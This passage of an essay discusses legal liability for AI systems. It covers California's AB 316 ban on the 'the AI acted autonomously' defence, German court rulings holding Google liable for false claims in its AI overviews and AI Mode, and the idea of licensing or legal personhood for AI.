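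*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a May analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the bill's supporters cited the Air Canada case and argued that companies should not be able to avoid liability by blaming their products. The committee's staff thought that no defendant in California had yet used this defence and that it would probably fail anyway. Opponents feared that the bill would make companies liable for any harm associated with AI, but the staff replied that it left the grounds for liability unchanged.

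The analysis states that AI systems "are not responsible actors", but it also describes the ability to learn and act autonomously as AI's hallmark. These statements are compatible because, as with Ted's dog, something can act without being to blame. The analysis also notes that the owner of a dangerous animal can be liable for the harm it does even if the owner took reasonable care.

The final statute still allows defendants to present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's fault. If a gardening company's robot mower leaves a lawn and injures a cyclist, the company may not argue in its defence that the mower acted autonomously. It may still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the mower would leave the lawn, or that a hacker had altered its software. The committee's analysis had quoted another committee's view that the bill was meant to prevent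 defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. Because the final text allows evidence about foreseeability, courts may have to decide how far defendants can use such evidence to make the forbidden argument.

The California statute forbids the argument that a machine acted independently of its maker and its operator, and it would apply even if the argument were true. Its purpose is to make sure that an injured person has somebody to sue.

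### Search engines that write their own answers

Two German courts have since ruled on false statements in Google's search products. The Munich case concerned AI overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its list of links. According to Sonntagsblatt's *Landgericht München*, these summaries mixed up information about two Munich publishers with information about dubious companies and wrongly connected the publishers with fraud and subscription traps.

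Google argued that it was not responsible for the data processing and did not adopt other people's information as its own. German courts had previously accepted that an ordinary search engine has only limited liability, because it merely helps people find what others have written. The headnotes to LG München I (2026), the judgment of 28 May, instead treat AI overviews as Google's own content. The court found that the overviews summarised the search results in their own words and structure, and contained claims that appeared nowhere in those results. Kumari, in *Who's liable when AI gets it wrong?*, reports that the court described these as "independent, new and substantive statements".

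In this case, independence increased Google's liability. The overviews were independent of the websites they drew on, so Google could not pass responsibility to their owners. The judges attributed the statements to Google because it offered the service and only it could influence the algorithms. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers this theory of liability unusual, although the underlying falsehood was ordinary. The decision was not final when Sonntagsblatt reported it.

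The judges could reach this result without deciding whether the system had originated the false claims in any deeper sense. Google's engineers did not choose the claims and would presumably have removed them if asked in advance, but the company was still held responsible for them.

In the other case, an AI answer confused two professors. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, explains that a colleague alerted a doctor in August 2026 to what Google's AI Mode had written about him. It said he had been suspended from work, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. Google declined to act when the doctor complained, and the Aachen Regional Court then prohibited the false answers in urgent proceedings. The remedy did not depend on whether an agent had produced them.

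### When an ascription makes itself true

Some ascriptions create the status they describe. A company is a legal person because the law recognises it as one, and a legislature could in principle give AI systems a similar status. Timaite and Castelle think this unlikely in the near future and worry that companies would use it to avoid liability. They are more favourable to licensing and cite driverless cars in California, where the state has both granted and revoked permission to operate.

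A car has such permission only because officials grant it, and loses it when they withdraw it. The attribution view is correct about statuses of this kind. But revoking the permission does not change the car's steering software or its reasons, if it has any, for turning left.
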